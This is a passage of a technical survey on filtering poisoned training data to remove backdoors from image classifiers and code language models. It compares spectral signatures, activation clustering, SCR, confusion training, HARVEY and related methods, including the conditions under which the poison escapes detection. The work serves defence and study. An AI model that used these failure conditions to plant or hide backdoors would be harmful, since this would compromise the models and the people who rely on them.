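These runs support the idea that absorption helps detection, but they don't isolate its effect. The attacks with high success rates also had different triggers, and a more conspicuous trigger might both succeed more often and stand out more in the features regardless of absorption. Doubling the number of airplanes raised the success rate from 74.2% to 89.8% and cut missed images from 57 to 7, but it also doubled the number of images the filter could delete and relaxed the condition on the gap. In every run, the filter was also given the true number of poisoned images.

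The missed poison did little harm in these runs. After retraining, attack success was never more than 1.5 points above that of a clean network. This makes sense if the filter mostly misses images that the network had not learned much from. But the defender may well train a different network on the filtered data. In many cases, 250 poisoned images were enough to install a backdoor in the ResNet that Tran and colleagues used, but not in VGG. A defender who filtered with VGG features and then trained the ResNet could leave in poison that had little effect on VGG but would install a backdoor in the ResNet.

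The amplification by training seems to be needed, since the method failed on raw pixels. The filter also needed the direction of greatest variation in the learned features, because simpler statistics did badly. Poisoned images tended to have longer representation vectors than clean ones, but the two ranges of lengths overlapped substantially. Projecting the vectors onto a random direction did not separate the groups either.

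The gap has to be wide relative to $\sigma$, so the filter might miss poison in a very varied class. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and poisoned it with marked automobiles. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they reversed the attack and labelled marked pets as automobiles, at most six poisoned images remained. Cats and dogs together are still not very varied, and a class such as "household objects" could be harder to filter.

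### When the network learns the backdoor and the filter still fails

Qi and colleagues write the post-hoc workflow behind these filters as an optimisation problem. A decision rule $\xi$ judges each example by its representation, or by something else that the model computes. After training a model $\tilde\theta$ on the suspect data $\tilde D$ with an ordinary training procedure $\mathcal A$, the defender looks for the rule that solves

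$$\max_{\xi}\ \text{TP}(\xi,\tilde\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{FP}(\xi,\tilde\theta)\le \delta\,|\tilde D|,\qquad \tilde\theta=\mathcal A(\tilde D)$$

and applies the rule to the whole dataset. TP and FP are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples that the rule flags, and $\delta$ is a limit on false alarms. Nobody can solve this exactly, because counting the poisoned examples would require knowing which they are, so in practice defenders try rules that seem plausible.

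The defender chooses only $\xi$. Ordinary training produces the model, and if that model places poisoned and clean images in the same region, even the best $\xi$ can do little. Qi and colleagues propose choosing the training procedure as well. They point out that this cannot lower the best achievable result, since ordinary training remains an option. This leaves open which other procedure a defender should use.

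Their experiments show that absorption is not enough by itself. The Trojan attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 150 images poisoned, or 0.3% of the whole dataset. The spectral signature filter found only 18% of the poisoned images on average over three runs, and after retraining the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time.

The features did contain the information needed to find the poison. SPECTRE, which also uses features from a network trained on the poisoned data, found all of the Trojan images. It estimates how clean images vary and rescales the features so that this variation is about equal in every direction. Directions in which clean images vary a lot then no longer hide the poison.

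A trigger is *encoded* if its presence can be read from the representation, for example by a linear classifier trained to detect it. It is *salient* if it also shifts the representation enough for a filter to detect it without prior information about the trigger. In this experiment, the Trojan trigger was encoded but not salient enough for a filter that uses only the direction of greatest variation.

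*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) reports a more extreme case with activation clustering, a filter that divides the representations of each class into two groups and treats an unusually small group as poison. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time, but the filter flagged none of the 50,000 training images in any of five runs.

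A likely reason is that there was too much poison. If the 10% refers to the whole dataset, the attacker relabelled about 5,000 images, which would make up about half of the target class. A rule that looks for a small group would then find nothing, even if the two groups separated clearly. But the method can fail at low rates too. In tests by Qi and colleagues, activation clustering found none of the poison from an attack that used only 150 poisoned images and had a 99.3% success rate.

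#### Low poison rates and other datasets

Qi and colleagues plotted the features of images poisoned by blending a faint pattern over the whole picture. The poisoned images were easier to tell apart from clean ones when they made up 1% of the dataset than when they made up 0.1%. This is consistent with the separation condition, which on CIFAR-10 requires a gap of about $8\sigma$ in the target class at 1% (500 images) and about $25\sigma$ at 0.1% (50 images). Reducing the number of poisoned images can weaken the signature much more than it weakens the backdoor.

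The same filter can also do well on one dataset and badly on another. SPECTRE found at least 77.8% of the poison in each of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, but none of it in four of the nine attacks on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the features separating differently across datasets, which the defender cannot control after ordinary training.

The choice of dataset also changes the cost of a filter. The spectral signature filter deletes images from every class, and traffic signs come in 43 mostly small classes. With the simplest patch trigger, it flagged 38.3% of the clean traffic signs and only 4.2% of the clean CIFAR-10 images. (The poison rate was also higher for the traffic signs, at 1% instead of 0.3%.)

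An attacker can also design poison whose representations mix with those of clean images. The spectral signature filter found 51.6%, 25.3% and 1.1% of the poison in three such attacks on CIFAR-10.

#### The network's architecture

Even on the same data, the separation depends on which network the defender trains. Qi and colleagues took one of those three attacks, with 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, and compared the features of a standard ResNet-18 (11.2 million weights) with those of a ResNet-20 adapted to small images (270,000 weights). The poisoned images stood apart much more clearly in the larger network. Qi and colleagues don't test why, but a small network may have less room to represent the trigger separately from everything else.

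Small networks can work well. The ResNet that Tran and colleagues used had at most 64 filters in a layer, and it separated pixel-sized triggers very well. The evidence fits the claim that architecture matters most when the trigger is hard to detect.

The defender can take features from a different network than the one they deploy, so they can choose one that separates poisoned images from clean ones well, and its accuracy on ordinary images hardly matters. But the defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, so they can't measure how well each candidate network separates them.

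### Looking beyond the first direction in code models

Researchers working on code models have used the spectral signature filter widely, often with settings inherited from earlier work. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) checked those settings in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. In their main tests, CodeBERT and CodeT5 write a short English summary of a Python function. The attacker wants the model to give the same fixed summary for any function that contains a trigger.

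They tried three types of trigger (always identical, varied at random, and adapted to each function) at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole dataset. Without a filter, all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time. For each attack, they tried 28 versions of the filter, which differed in the network supplying the features, the share of data deleted (10% or 15%), and the number $k$ of directions used for the score. They tried values of $k$ from 1 to 50; the original filter uses 1, and the usual setting for code is 10.

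The usual setting did worse than the best one in six of the nine attacks. On average across those six, the attack success rate after filtering was 41.67 percentage points lower with the best setting, although in one of them both settings reduced it to 0%. With the randomly varied trigger at a 5% poison rate, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after filtering with the usual setting and 4.29% of the time with the best one. At a 10% poison rate, the same trigger succeeded at least 99.02% of the time under every setting.

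Le and colleagues found the best filter setting by retraining a model for each setting and testing it with the attacker's trigger. A real defender doesn't know the trigger and can't tune the filter this way, so these results show its best-case performance.

The best $k$ depends on the poison rate. At a 1% rate, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the filter used three directions or fewer, and 10.8% of the time when it used ten or more. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions did slightly better, by 6.4 and 1.5 points, but both differences were well within the margins of error.

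The covariance formula may explain the result at 1%. The poison adds variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, which for small $\varepsilon$ can easily be less than the variance from ordinary differences between functions, such as their length. The poison's direction then ranks lower, perhaps eighth or fifteenth, and a filter that checks only the first direction will miss it. The features still encode the trigger, so the filter can find it by checking more directions.

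A defender using this needs to know roughly how much of the data is poisoned. Le and colleagues suggest a crude test. If the defender's own test data come from the same poisoned source, a backdoored model will produce the attacker's fixed summary on the poisoned test examples, and those outputs will be scored as correct. At a 10% poison rate, the score for summary quality rose from 17.69 to about 26. A much higher score on local data than in the model's published results would therefore suggest heavy poisoning. At 1% the change was too small to reveal the poisoning, so a defender who sees no such jump should assume a low rate and use many directions.

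The choice of features also affected which poisoned functions the filter missed. When the trigger was adapted to each function, the filter tended to miss long functions with many branches if it used CodeBERT features, and short, simple ones if it used CodeT5 features. On average, CodeT5 features worked better against the adapted trigger, and CodeBERT features worked better against the other two types.

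#### A high detection rate is a weak guide

Researchers usually judge a filter by its true positive rate, because checking the attack success rate means training another model. Le and colleagues compared the two across all of their runs and found a correlation of only 0.311. The share of clean examples among those the filter keeps correlated much more strongly with the attack success rate, at 0.761.

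Differences in the amount of poison explain part of this contrast. The final model's behavior depends on how much poison it trains on, and catching 90% of the poison leaves 10 poisoned examples if there were 100, but 1,000 if there were 10,000. However, the contrast also appears within a single poison rate. At 5%, the correlation was −0.045 for the true positive rate and 0.569 for the share of clean examples kept. This is hard to explain, because once the poison rate and the number of deletions are fixed, each measure determines the other, and the two deletion rates in the test should change the ranking only slightly. The general warning against relying on true positive rates is reasonable, but these figures need an independent check.

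Neither measure is available to a real defender, since both require knowing which examples are poisoned. Even a very clean dataset may not be clean enough to stop an attack. In a smaller test with the newer Qwen2.5-Coder model, more than 99.9% of the examples that the filter kept were clean, but the attack with the identical trigger still succeeded 100% of the time. Using 50 directions instead of ten halved the success rates of the other two attacks, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. Such round figures suggest very few triggered test examples, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

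### SCR: subtracting what clean examples can explain

Using more directions is one way to find a trigger that is encoded but not salient. Yang and colleagues' method, SCR, instead tries to make the poison stand out by first removing ordinary variation. It estimates that variation from a trusted set of 30 images per class, but still takes its features from a network trained on all of the suspect data.

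Take one of the marked airplanes labelled "bird". SCR tries to rebuild its representation $h_i$ as a weighted mixture of the representations $h_j^r$ of the 30 trusted birds. It chooses the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ separately for each image, by solving

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\lVert h_i-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j^r\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 \qquad\text{with}\quad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1$$

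The term with $\lambda$ discourages the mixture from relying on just a few trusted images. Since the weights are positive and add up to one, the mixture is always a weighted average of the trusted birds' features. The difference between $h_i$ and the best mixture is the image's residual $r_i$. A real bird with an unusual pose may be fairly close to some mixture of the 30, but if none of the trusted birds has the grey pixel, no mixture can reproduce the network's response to it, so that response should stay in the residual.

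A large residual alone is weak evidence, because 30 birds can't cover every kind of bird. SCR therefore looks for many residuals that point the same way:

1. For each class $c$, it models the residuals as a mixture of two groups, one centred at zero and the other at an unknown shift $u_c$. It then estimates $u_c$ and the size of the second group.
2. It compares the length of the shift across all classes. A class counts as suspicious only if its shift exceeds the median by more than ten times the typical deviation from the median. If no class stands out, SCR deletes nothing.
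3. In a suspicious class, it scores each image by how far its residual extends along $u_c$.
4. It sets the cut-off from the trusted images, after rebuilding each of them from the other 29. The aim is for only about 1% of clean images to score above the cut-off.

The defender doesn't have to know the target class or the number of poisoned images, which removes the most awkward requirement of the spectral signature filter. The method does need a clean trusted set, which is difficult to obtain.

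Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of those attacks on each of two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On every dataset, SCR caught an average of more than 99.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged an average of less than 2% of the clean ones. In its worst setting, it caught 98.2% of the poisoned images. SPECTRE caught an average of 86% on CIFAR-10 and about 66% on the other two datasets, even though it was given the true target class and the number of poisoned images. When the three datasets contained no poison, SCR flagged no class and deleted no images.

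Yang and colleagues plotted a network's features in two dimensions for one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, and the clean and poisoned images overlapped. Subtracting the ordinary variation left residuals that separated much more clearly, and SCR found all the poisoned images. So the network had encoded the trigger, but the ordinary variation had obscured it.

Using the average of the trusted images in place of a mixture fitted to each image lowered SCR's true positive rate to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and to 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Scoring images by the length of the residual and ignoring its direction lowered the rate to 70.2% and 25.5%. Without the step that picks suspicious classes, SCR found just as much poison but flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images, because the shift estimated for a clean class is a chance pattern in its images, and many of them score highly along it.

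SCR also depended less on the architecture than earlier filters seem to. Its average true positive rate stayed above 98.9% with four different networks. None of these networks was as small as the ResNet-20 in the comparison by Qi and colleagues, so the test doesn't cover the case where that architecture did badly.

A low overall false positive rate can still mean losing a large share of the clean images in the affected class. On CIFAR-100, a rate of 0.43% amounts to a little over 200 clean images, and each class has only 500. If SCR removed images only from the target class, it deleted about two fifths of that class's genuine images. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about a fifth.

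After retraining with SCR, the attack success rate fell below 1% on all three datasets, and overall accuracy was within 0.3 points of a network trained with only the poison removed. Accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower than that network's, but it was still close to or above that of a network trained on the original clean dataset, so the loss is probably tolerable for most uses.

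The step that picks suspicious classes assumes that the attacker targets a single class. An attack on many classes at once would raise the median shift that SCR compares each class with. Yang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

The main comparison also includes only attacks with a success rate above 80%. This is reasonable if the goal is to stop attacks that work, but it favors poison that the network has learned well. The airplane attack, which had a 74.2% success rate, would not have qualified, yet it left the most poison behind after filtering in the experiments by Tran and colleagues. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how SCR would handle poison that the first network has only partly learned but that a later network, with a different design or longer training, might learn more fully.

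## Repeated training and filtering

The train-filter-retrain cycle ends with a second network, trained on the images that the filter kept. This network's representations may expose poison that the first network's did not, so a defender can filter again, train a third network, and so on.

Let $D$ be the suspect dataset and $D_0 = D$ the first training set. Round $t$ of the loop is then

$$\theta_t=\mathcal A(D_t),\qquad s_t(z)=s(z;\theta_t),\qquad D_{t+1}=U(D,D_t,s_t)$$

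Here $\mathcal A$ is the training procedure, $s$ gives each example $z$ a score computed with the network $\theta_t$, and $U$ is the rule that picks the next training set. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when the rule stops changing the training set. Some rules pick only from $D_t$, so an image dropped by mistake cannot return. Others pick from all of $D$ each round, so a later network can bring the image back.

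Published loops differ most in what they want the next training set to be:

- A *removal loop* drops the most suspicious examples and trains on the rest. It aims to end with a clean dataset.
- A *concentration loop* keeps the most suspicious examples and drops the rest, so that each network learns the backdoor better than the last. The final network serves only as a detector.
- A *growing loop* starts from a small set that is probably mostly clean and enlarges or replaces it as the networks get better at telling clean examples from poisoned ones.

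### Removing suspects and retraining

A fixed quota is the simplest rule for a removal loop, but repeating it deletes many clean images. Suppose a defender runs Tran and colleagues' filter on the airplane data three times and deletes 375 images from the bird class each time. That removes 1,125 of the class's 5,250 images. Only 250 images in the class are poisoned, so at least 875 of the deleted images are real birds, or 17.5% of the 5,000 real birds in the class. A defender who doesn't know the target class has to apply the quota to all ten classes. Three rounds then delete 11,250 images, of which at least 11,000 are clean, or 22% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

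The quota does not depend on how much poison earlier rounds removed. The first round removed 193 airplanes and left 57, yet the second would delete another 375 images from the class. A defender could reduce the quota to match the remaining poison, but would need to know how much the first round removed.

Qi and colleagues measured the effect of a removal quota on data that contained no poison. On CIFAR-10, the spectral signature filter flagged 15% of the images, and a network retrained on the rest classified 91.3% of test images correctly, down from 94.1% without filtering. Three rounds with the same quota would remove 45% of the dataset. On clean traffic signs, a single round flagged 39.1% of the images.

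A filter avoids this if its rule allows it to delete nothing. SCR, for example, removes images only from classes that stand out from the others. Activation clustering deletes a cluster only if it is small for its class, but the version that Qi and colleagues ran, with a limit of 35% of the class, still flagged 3.5% of clean CIFAR-10.

#### The retraining check in activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposes activation clustering and also describes a way to check a suspect cluster by retraining. The defender trains a new network on all the data except the cluster, then has it classify the images left out. If they are real birds, the new network should mostly classify them as birds, because it learned birds from the rest of the class. If they are airplanes with a grey pixel, it should mostly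 classify them as airplanes, because it wasn't trained on images with the pixel.

The check compares $l$, the number of left-out images that the new network assigns to their given label, with $p$, the number it assigns to the most common other class. The defender treats the cluster as poison if $l/p$ is below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues suggest setting to 1. Suppose a cluster of 220 images labeled "bird" contains 200 marked airplanes and 20 birds, and the new network classifies 190 of them as airplanes and 25 as birds. The ratio is 25/190, or about 0.13, so the defender deletes the cluster. The most common other class, here airplanes, also shows which class the attacker took the images from.

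This is a better test than the size of the cluster because it checks whether the labels fit the images. But it works only if the new network is free of the backdoor, which requires the clustering to have put nearly all of the poison in the suspect cluster. Suppose it caught 125 of the 250 airplanes. The other 125 stay in the training data and, if the trigger is strong enough, teach the new network the same link between the pixel and "bird". That network then classifies the left-out airplanes as birds, the ratio comes out high, and the defender returns the cluster to the training data, including the 125 airplanes that the clustering had caught.

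Clean-label poison will usually pass the check, because the left-out images really are birds. The check also can't separate poison from clean images in the same cluster, because it tests only the clusters it is given.

### When a removal loop goes blind

A sensible rule ends the loop of training and filtering when a round flags no examples. An optimistic interpretation is that too little poison remains for the network to learn a backdoor, which would also leave the filter nothing to detect.

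A network trained on fewer marked airplanes should react less to the pixel, which narrows the gap between the representations of poisoned and clean images. The filter also needs a wider gap when there is less poison. After the first round, 57 airplanes remain among the 4,875 images labelled "bird", or 1.2% of the class, and the gap that guarantees separation in Tran and colleagues' lemma rises from about $11\sigma$ to about $23\sigma$. The spectral signature filter should therefore soon stop detecting the poison, which does no harm as long as the backdoor fades at least as fast.

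In the airplane case, one round of filtering was enough, since the second network treated marked airplanes almost as a clean one would. Tran and colleagues filtered only once, but a second round would probably have found few of the 57 remaining poisoned images, and the defender would have lost little by stopping.

A round that flags nothing can mean either that the backdoor is gone or that the filter has missed it. Qi and colleagues ran activation clustering on several attacks that poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10, or 150 images. In four of them it found none of the poison, and a network retrained on the filtered data still gave the attacker's class for 97.9% to 99.8% of triggered inputs. The filter missed the poison because the trigger wasn't salient to it, although the network had learned the poison almost perfectly. A loop built on this filter would stop after one round with the backdoor intact.

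If a filter finds no poison, an easy precaution is to train again on the same data with a different random seed and repeat the filtering before trusting the result. Against a blended trigger, activation clustering found 65.6% of the poison on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. Two runs that found about 98% and one that found nothing would give those figures. The attack success rates after retraining (31.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 41.3 points) also fit two successes and one complete failure. If that is what happened, a defender who stopped after the failed run would have kept the backdoor, and one more training run would probably have exposed it.

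#### Whether the leftovers matter for another model

The 57 poisoned airplane images had little effect on the network that Tran and colleagues retrained. But their comparison of ResNet and VGG suggests that poison one network barely learns can still plant a backdoor in another.

The number of poisoned images left after filtering doesn't reliably predict that risk, because triggers differ so much in strength. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, the spectral signature filter left about 12 of the 150 images with the blended trigger, and the attack then succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% when another method had removed all 150. The few remaining blended images thus had a larger effect than 57 airplane images with one grey pixel.

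The network used for filtering also affects which poison remains. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* includes results for D-ST, which splits a dataset once, according to how much each image's features change when the image is transformed. D-ST caught 99.98% of the images with a patch trigger when it used a ResNet-18, but 7.28% when it used a much smaller network.

A defender can reduce the risk by running the last round of filtering with the same architecture and training length as the deployed model. If the filter then misses poison because it didn't learn it, the deployed model probably won't learn it either. This doesn't help someone who publishes a filtered dataset for others to train on.

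### Concentrating the poison

If filters need a strongly learned backdoor, a defender can make the backdoor stronger, in a network that nobody will deploy.

Suppose that each round keeps a share $r$ of the data and a share $q$ of the poison. After $k$ rounds, a poison rate of $\rho$ has become

$$\rho_k=\rho\left(\frac{q}{r}\right)^{k}$$

In the ideal case, every round keeps all of the poison and half of the data, so the poisoning rate doubles each time. After four rounds, a rate of 0.3% of the whole dataset becomes 4.8%. On CIFAR-10, the 150 poisoned images are then among 3,125 images instead of 50,000. If the remaining clean images are spread evenly across the classes, the poison's share of the target class has grown from about 3% to about a third, and the gap that the spectral signature lemma requires has fallen from $14\sigma$ to about $4\sigma$.

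Small errors accumulate over the rounds. If each round keeps 90% of the poison, the poison rate after four rounds is 3.1%, and only 98 of the 150 poisoned images are left. If the score is no better than chance, $q$ equals $r$ and the poison rate stays the same. If the score is worse than chance, the loop lowers the poison rate and concentrates something else, such as the easiest clean images. The first round is the most prone to error because its scores come from a network trained at the original, low poison rate.

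#### Confusion training

Confusion training, the method of Qi and colleagues, makes the first round easier by damaging what the network knows about ordinary images. It needs a small reserved set of clean images, 2,000 in the standard setup. These needn't have labels, since a network trained on the suspect data can supply labels that are good enough. On CIFAR-10, one round goes as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the current training set, so that it learns both the classes and the backdoor.
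2. Continue training for 6,000 steps. Each step uses one batch of suspect images with their given labels and one batch of reserved images with random wrong labels.
3. Compute the loss of every image in the original dataset, and keep the images with the lowest loss as the next training set.

The two batches in the second step have very different weights:

$$\ell_{\text{total}}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ell_{\text{suspect}}+\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\,\ell_{\text{reserved}}$$

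With $\lambda=20$, the wrong labels count 19 times as much as the suspect data. The network repeatedly trains on real birds labelled "truck" or "frog", so the features that normally indicate a bird stop predicting "bird". None of the reserved images has the grey pixel, so they don't weaken the link between the pixel and "bird". The suspect batches keep reinforcing that link, and the network continues to fit the marked airplanes while it fits the clean images less and less well.

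The method draws new wrong labels at every step because a large network would memorise fixed ones along with all of the suspect data, and every image would then look like poison. The random labels also never include the true one. A network that cannot recognise birds would still label a bird correctly one time in ten by chance, and excluding the true label lowers that rate, which reduces false alarms.

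The method runs six rounds. After the first five, it keeps 1/2, 1/5, 1/25, 1/50 and 1/100 of the full dataset. This shrinks the dataset much faster than halving it each round would. The table shows both schedules for 150 poisoned images, assuming every round keeps all of them.

| After round | Halving: images kept | Poison rate | Confusion training: images kept | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
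| Start | 50,000 | 0.3% | 50,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 25,000 | 0.6% | 25,000 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 12,500 | 1.2% | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 6,250 | 2.4% | 2,000 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 3,125 | 4.8% | 1,000 | 15% |
| 5 | 1,562 | 9.6% | 500 | 30% |

After the last round, the basic rule flags an image if the confused network predicts its given label, because by then the network should get most clean images wrong. To avoid flagging clean images in classes without poisoned images, the method first looks for suspicious classes. It divides the images of each class into those the network fits and those it doesn't, and compares how well two bell-shaped clusters describe their features with how well one does. The class is suspicious if two clusters make the data more than twice as likely per image, on average. The method then removes the images that the network fits, but only from suspicious classes.

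Qi and colleagues tested this method on eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on traffic signs, most of them at poison rates between 0.3% and 1% of the whole dataset. The method found between 94.2% and 100% of the poison, and after retraining no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. On the Trojan attack, it found all of the poison, while the spectral signature filter had found 18%. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images and 1% poison, it found at least 99.5% of the poison and flagged 0.1% of the clean images. It also worked well on a malware dataset with 600,000 entries.

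On CIFAR-10, confusion training wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images, or about 1,750. As with SCR, a low overall rate can include a large loss in one class. The method deletes images only from suspicious classes, so if all 1,750 came from the target class, that class lost roughly a third of its genuine images. On a dataset with no poison, the method flagged 2.2% of the images and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.2%.

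Qi and colleagues also prove that in a simplified case, a linear classifier on two bell-shaped classes, some number of confusion training steps separates nearly all of the poison from nearly all of the clean data. The theorem doesn't specify this number, and 6,000 is an empirical choice.

The method gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, even after Qi and colleagues tuned the settings for each. They think the procedure needs networks that are easy to train. That is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result, where confusion training flagged none of the poison because only the last layers could change. Reserving fewer images mainly raises the false positive rate. With 250, the method still found more than 95% of the poison in most attacks but flagged many more clean images, because a small sample represents ordinary images less well.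 Detection also fell for several of the harder attacks when the poisoning rate was 0.1%.

Errors in the early rounds do limited damage, because each round ranks the entire original dataset again. If the first network puts some marked airplanes in the high-loss half, the second network trains without them but still scores them afterwards. As long as it has learned the pixel from the remaining ones, it will give them a low loss and they will return to the training set. The loop can't recover if so few marked airplanes are left in the training set that the second network doesn't learn the pixel.

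An error in the reserved set would be worse. If some of those images had the trigger, the method would train the network, with 19 times the weight, to give triggered images random labels, which would erase the link between trigger and label that the method relies on. Qi and colleagues assume that the set is clean. Other defences do poorly when their trusted sets are slightly contaminated, which suggests that this assumption deserves care.

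#### Learning the backdoor without a trusted set

HARVEY, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, produces a set with a higher proportion of poisoned images without using reserved images. It relies on the observation that networks usually learn poisoned images more easily than clean ones, so the images with the lowest loss after brief training are disproportionately poisoned.

The method ranks the images by a loss that reduces to $C\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the image's own label and $C$ is a constant. Because this loss can't exceed $C$, a threshold of $C/2$ always corresponds to $p = 1/2$. The paper gives $C/2$ as 4.61, which doesn't match its stated constants, but the rule is clear. The standard cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so it has no such natural threshold.

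The procedure begins with 20 epochs (passes over the data) of ordinary training on everything. The half of the dataset with the lowest loss becomes the first suspect set, and the other half counts provisionally as clean. HARVEY then throws this network away and starts a new one, which it refines over 20 rounds without starting again. In each round, it does three things:

1. It trains on the suspect set for ten epochs. When an image's loss drops below 0.01, training pushes it back up, which stops the network from memorising the clean images still in the set.
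2. It unlearns the provisionally clean set for one epoch, by raising the loss on every image there that the network classifies as labelled.
3. It scores the whole dataset again, splits it at $C/2$, and takes the lowest-loss half of the flagged part as the next suspect set. It tops up any class that has almost disappeared.

The provisionally clean half serves the same purpose as the reserved images in confusion training. It makes the network unlearn ordinary classification so that mainly the backdoor remains. Without the unlearning step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the final training fell to between 80.9% and 88.1%, depending on the attack, compared with about 93% for the full method, and the attack success rate rose to as much as 8.1%.

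The extra step that recovers clean target-class images returns flagged images to the clean set if the network from the first round has a high loss on them. When the researchers used the network from the ninth round instead, it already had a low loss on clean target-class images, and accuracy fell.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, HARVEY caught between 98.5% and 100% of the poison in six attacks, and after retraining the attack success rate stayed below 2%. Between 25% and 44% of the images it discarded were clean, but final accuracy was at most 0.7 points below that of an undefended network and sometimes slightly above it. The case with the most poison left, 73 images by calculation, had a success rate of 1.2%, so here too the remaining poison did no visible harm to the network trained on it.

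However, these results come from favourable conditions, with 10% of the whole dataset poisoned in the dirty-label attacks and half of the target class in the clean-label one. With 5,000 poisoned images, the first halving alone can raise the poison rate to 20%. An attack at 0.3% would need about six perfect halvings to reach that rate. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports that the method also stopped attacks at lower rates, but its detailed splitting results are all at high rates, so they are weak evidence of how well the splitting works at 0.3%.

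An early error can reinforce itself here, unlike in confusion training. If a marked airplane lands in the provisionally clean half, the unlearning step raises its loss, which makes the next split more likely to put it there again. The step acts only on images that the network classifies as labelled. A marked airplane is classified that way when the backdoor is working, so unlearning it also weakens the backdoor for the other marked airplanes. The thousands of images in the suspect set would probably outweigh a handful of such errors, but if the first split were poor, the loop could train the detector to ignore the trigger.

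The researchers also tested HARVEY on data where something other than poison was easy to learn, by replacing some clean images with many copies of one picture. HARVEY discarded more clean data as a result, and accuracy fell to between 88.1% and 92.3%. The method still removed nearly all of the poison, and no attack succeeded more than 2.6% of the time.

### Growing a clean set

A network that has learned only clean images should do badly on dirty-label poison, as META-SIFT assumes. A growing loop uses this by training on a small set, adding the examples on which the network does best, and repeating.

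Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, start from a few clean images per class and divide the data into two pools. The network learns from the clean pool with labels and from the polluted pool without them, so a clean image in the wrong pool isn't wasted. The clean pool grows in three stages:

- At first, it takes the images with the lowest loss in each class separately, so that no class is left behind.
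- Later, it takes the lowest-loss images from the dataset as a whole.
- Last come the hard clean images, which have a high loss just as poison does. To tell them apart, the method trains a copy of the network for one epoch on all the data with labels and compares how far each image's loss falls. A network picks up a trigger quickly, so the loss on poison drops steeply, and the images whose loss drops least join the clean pool.

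If a few marked airplanes get into the clean pool early, the network starts to learn the link between the pixel and their label. Its loss on the other marked airplanes then falls, so they look clean and join the pool too, which strengthens the link further. A loop that picks afresh from the whole dataset can in principle reverse this, but it picks using the same network that has learned the link. The small trusted set at the start is meant to prevent the problem, but it makes the method depend on clean examples again.

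*Two Sides of the Same Coin* argues that this approach is also harder than learning the backdoor, since a network must become good at the ordinary task before its loss is very informative. The paper's comparisons are consistent with that argument but don't settle it. With a small network on CIFAR-10, D-ST, which looks for clean images, caught 39% of the poison on average, while HARVEY caught 99.7%. But D-ST makes only one fixed split, and the comparison leaves out Gao and colleagues' method, which needs clean examples.

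#### Alternating between the model and the data

*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs no clean examples. It starts with the backdoored network and a random sample of the suspect data, including poisoned examples, then alternates between improving the network and improving the sample.

Small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and in a clean network the mistakes are spread about evenly over the other classes. In a backdoored network, Mu and colleagues found that more than 40% of such images were classified as the target class. The features of the altered images also resembled those of triggered images. For one trigger, the average distance between the two sets of features was 15.9, compared with 48.1 when the altered images came from a clean network. The method can therefore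 use altered images in place of the unknown trigger.

Each round has three steps:

1. Alter every image in the sample so that the current network misclassifies it, then train the network to give the altered images their original labels. This weakens the link between trigger-like features and the target class.
2. Train further on the unaltered images in the sample, to restore ordinary accuracy.
3. Give every image in the whole dataset to the original backdoored network and to the repaired one. Images on which the two give similar outputs count as clean, and the most similar ones become the next sample.

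The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors of class scores, $a(x;\theta')$ from the backdoored network and $a(x;\theta_t)$ from the repaired one:

$$S(x)=\frac{\langle a(x;\theta'),\,a(x;\theta_t)\rangle}{\lVert a(x;\theta')\rVert\,\lVert a(x;\theta_t)\rVert}$$

A marked airplane should get a low score, because the backdoored network classifies it as a bird and the repaired one classifies it as an airplane. The method takes only the top 10% or 20% of the dataset at first, then the top 70% later, when the ranking is more reliable.

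On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned by a blended trigger, the average precision of the ranking rose from 0.25 to 0.93 over the rounds. This score almost certainly measures how well the ranking finds poisoned images, although Mu and colleagues describe it as a score for finding clean ones. With 90% of the images clean, even the worst possible ranking would score 0.74 for finding clean images. A random ranking would score about 0.10 for finding poisoned ones, so the loop started slightly better than chance.

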